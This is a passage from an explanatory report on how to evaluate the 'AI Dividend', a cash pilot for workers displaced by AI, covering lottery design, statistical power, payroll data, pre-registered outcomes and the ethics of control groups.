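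A program can admit people in stages and still use a lottery. The Compton researchers recruited households in four batches over seven weeks. The Compton Community Development Corporation, which managed the payments with F4GI, wanted payments to start quickly, so about 55 percent of the first batch won them, compared with 17 percent of the last. Balakrishnan and colleagues planned to weight the households so that these changing odds would not distort the comparison. The AI Dividend could hold a lottery each month among that month's eligible applicants.

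#### Applicants who sought help

People who apply have heard about the program, believe that AI cost them work and are willing to fill in a survey. They may be more determined or more desperate than other displaced workers. A lottery among applicants would correctly measure the effect on them, but the effect on people who didn't apply could differ. To generalize with known uncertainty, researchers would have to draw participants at random from the population of interest, which Bloom says is rarely possible in social research.

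How much this matters depends on the policy. The results would be fairly relevant to a government program that displaced workers had to apply for, because it would attract similar people. They would be less relevant to a payment that goes automatically to everyone an employer lays off.

#### Cash and mentoring together

If recipients found jobs sooner, another city would not know whether to copy the payments, the mentors or both. Splitting 50 recipients into two equal groups, one with mentoring and one without, would not help much, because the trial could detect only differences of 40 percentage points or more between them.

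Working together also makes recipients' results less independent, because one mentor with good contacts might place several people. If recipients work in groups of 10 and differences between groups account for about a tenth of the variation in outcomes, applying J-PAL's adjustment for clustered samples to the recipients raises the smallest detectable effect from 28 to about 34 points.

#### A known end date

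Recipients know the payments will stop, so they have reason to keep looking for work and to avoid commitments such as a more expensive apartment. Landry argues that short pilots may understate the benefits of cash, because a permanent payment would give people much more security. He cites a review of research on children that found large benefits only in studies of income parents could expect to last for years.

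The timing of the last survey can also affect its results. In the eleventh month of a one-year program, some recipients will be applying for more jobs to prepare for the end of the payments. The AI Dividend's terms run from six to 12 months, so surveying everyone on the same date would mix people who have months of payments left with people about to lose them.

#### Wages, prices, taxes and competition for jobs

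Fifty recipients at the full rate receive a total of $50,000 a month, far too little to change wages or prices. The pilot also can't measure the effect of taxes, because its funding is charitable. Landry warns that a universal basic income would cause inflation without higher taxes or lower spending elsewhere.

These omissions might not matter much for a national version of the AI Dividend. Employers have attributed about 5,000 layoffs a month to AI, and paying each of those workers $12,000 would cost roughly $700 million a year. The expanded child tax credit cost about $100 billion, and even for that program, according to Landry, congressional analysts estimated that wider effects on the economy would add less than 10 percent to the cost. An AI Dividend that also covered freelancers and graduates would cost more but still be far smaller than a basic income.

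Even in a small program, a recipient with a strong project might get a junior software job that would otherwise have gone to another graduate. The results would show one job gained, although total employment is unchanged. This is most likely in fields where many people apply for few openings, as the organizers say happens in entry-level tech. A trial could therefore find that mentoring works well for recipients without showing that it would reduce unemployment among graduates as a whole.

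### What a small program can establish

The pilot can show whether anyone can reliably identify workers displaced by AI. This test can include all applicants, who may far outnumber the people paid. Two staff members could judge the same 200 applications separately. If they agreed on 160, the agreement rate would be 80 percent, with a margin of error of less than six points either way. Frequent disagreement would be a warning for any government that wanted to base a benefit on the cause of a layoff. The organizers could also record what proof applicants had, such as a layoff notice or a client's email, and which kinds of workers had none.

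Fifty people are also enough to expose common practical problems. A problem that affects one recipient in ten, such as a payment card that doesn't work, will almost certainly occur at least once in a pilot of 50. For a problem that affects one in 50, the chance is about 64 percent. F4GI has sent payments for years, so the basic system probably works, but rolling admission and terms of different lengths may cause new errors.

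Researchers can learn how recipients use their money and time by following a few people closely. In Poverty Solutions' *Guaranteed Income to Grow Ann Arbor*, a University of Michigan team studied how recipients spent their payments and whether the money affected their business activities. For the AI Dividend, the most useful records would cover job applications, hours spent on projects and spending on courses. If hardly anyone paid for a course, researchers would need to reconsider the idea that cash provides time and money for retraining. But without a control group, such records can't show whether the payments changed how recipients spent their money or time.

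A small study can show how a stipend affects other benefits, because benefit rules usually treat people in the same position alike. If a state's unemployment office counts the stipend as income and reduces one recipient's benefit, other recipients in that state can expect the same. The organizers could publish what happened to recipients' unemployment insurance, food aid and health coverage in each state where they pay someone. This would cost little and help anyone planning a larger program.

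Finally, a pilot can supply numbers for planning a trial. J-PAL says researchers need to know in advance, among other things, how much outcomes vary and how many people will take part or drop out. A pilot's estimate of the effect itself is much less reliable. Suppose a trial with 50 people in each group suggests that payments raise employment by 10 percentage points. Planners who trusted this estimate would recruit about 390 people for each group of the next trial. If the true effect were four percentage points, that trial would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

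The pilot can also help researchers decide what to measure in a larger trial. If recipients say they turned down unsuitable jobs, for example, the larger trial should record job offers as well as employment. If most of them attend mentoring mainly for the company, it should measure isolation.

### A better trial for $3 million

With the $3 million they hoped to distribute in 2026, the organizers could pay 250 recipients for a year and compare them with 250 controls. They could do slightly better with fewer recipients and many more controls, because controls are cheaper. Suppose each control costs $600 a year, the amount OpenResearch paid its control group. J-PAL gives a rule for the best split:

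recipients ÷ controls = √(cost of a control ÷ cost of a recipient)

The ratio here is √(600 ÷ 12,000), or 0.22, which means between four and five controls for each recipient. The $3 million could pay 200 recipients and 1,000 controls, before the cost of mentors and researchers.

A lottery would assign eligible applicants to three groups. One hundred would receive cash alone, 100 would receive the same cash with mentoring and projects, and 1,000 would be controls. All recipients should get $1,000 a month for 12 months, whether or not they find work, so that differences in payment terms do not distort the results.

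| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients and controls | 200 and 1,000 | 11 points |
| Cash alone and controls | 100 and 1,000 | 15 points |
| Cash with mentoring and cash alone | 100 and 100 | 20 points |

This trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the 13-point fall in Compton among people with little or no work, but it would probably miss a four-point effect. It would also provide little evidence about mentoring unless the mentoring worked extremely well, and the training in Seattle and Denver gives no reason to expect that.

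Information from before the lottery would make the trial slightly more precise. If earlier earnings, age and time out of work explained a fifth of the variation in later employment, the smallest detectable effect on employment would fall from 11 points to about 10. Repeating the trial elsewhere would help far more. If ten cities used the same design and combined their results, they could detect an effect of about 3.4 points on employment and a six-point difference between cash alone and cash with mentoring. Existing pilots are hard to combine, partly because they define employment differently, as Corinth and Mayhew found.

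#### Payroll records

Payroll records would cover people who ignore surveys, but researchers need participants' permission to use them, and too few people gave it in Compton. The AI Dividend could ask for permission on the application form, before anyone knows who has won. It would then have records for similar shares of all three groups.

Payroll records miss most freelance income, so copywriters and contractors would also need to share tax returns or invoices. Recipients might live in several states, and each state has its own rules for access to payroll records. Researchers would still need short surveys on stress, debt and housing, but the main result would not depend on who answered them.

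#### Outcomes chosen in advance

The organizers should decide before the first lottery draw which results matter most. For employment, two measures would be enough: whether someone has any earnings a year after the lottery, and how much they earn in total over two years. With the two-year total, the program would get credit if a longer job search led to a better-paid job.

The Compton plan is a useful model. The researchers marked their main outcomes, grouped related questions into indices and described how they would correct for testing several outcomes. When their first results puzzled them, they added a dated section listing the extra questions they would ask in a second survey, so readers can tell which ideas came before the data.

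#### Follow-up after the payments end

Someone who spends six months improving a project may look worse off than someone in the control group after a year and better off after two. The trial should therefore track earnings for at least a year after the last payment, which would cost little using payroll records. The UBI piloters network (2026), a newsletter for people who run cash pilots, calls the question of whether financial gains last "largely unanswered" and describes a randomized study that looked for them 18 months after a program ended.

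### Is a lottery fair?

One objection to a lottery is that it may give money to someone who can manage without it and turn away someone who is about to lose their home. Staff who read the applications could avoid this. The people turned away would also supply data for a study that does little for them.

If more eligible people apply than the program can pay, some must be turned away however recipients are chosen. A lottery does not reduce the number of recipients, and it gives no advantage to people who know the organizers or write persuasive applications. But if the program can pay every eligible applicant, withholding payments to create a control group would be hard to defend. The AI Dividend's organizers do not appear to have said how many eligible people have applied.

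A lottery can also give needier households better odds, as Chelsea's did. Suppose 100 applicants are at risk of homelessness and have a one-in-two chance, while 300 others have a one-in-six chance. Fifty people from each group would win. People at risk would make up half of the recipients but only a sixth of the controls, so comparing all recipients with all controls would make the payments look less effective than they are. Researchers can correct this by comparing recipients with controls within each group and then combining the two results. The organizers could also reserve some places outside the lottery for the most urgent cases and leave those people out of the study.

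Program staff sometimes accept a trial more readily if fewer people are assigned to the control group. The National JTPA Study of job training assigned two thirds of applicants to the program and one third to the control group. Bloom reports that this made the study much easier to accept politically and raised the minimum detectable effect by only about 6 percent more than an even split would. This approach helps only if the program has enough places, as job training did but an expensive monthly payment probably would not.

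The design with 1,000 controls raises an ethical problem that the scarcity of places does not resolve, because paying the controls would take $600,000, enough to support another 50 people for a year. The organizers could avoid this by relying on payroll records and paying controls only for short surveys, or by raising the research money separately. They could also promise controls the full payments later, but some might then put off taking a job, and the trial would lose its comparison group for the follow-up.
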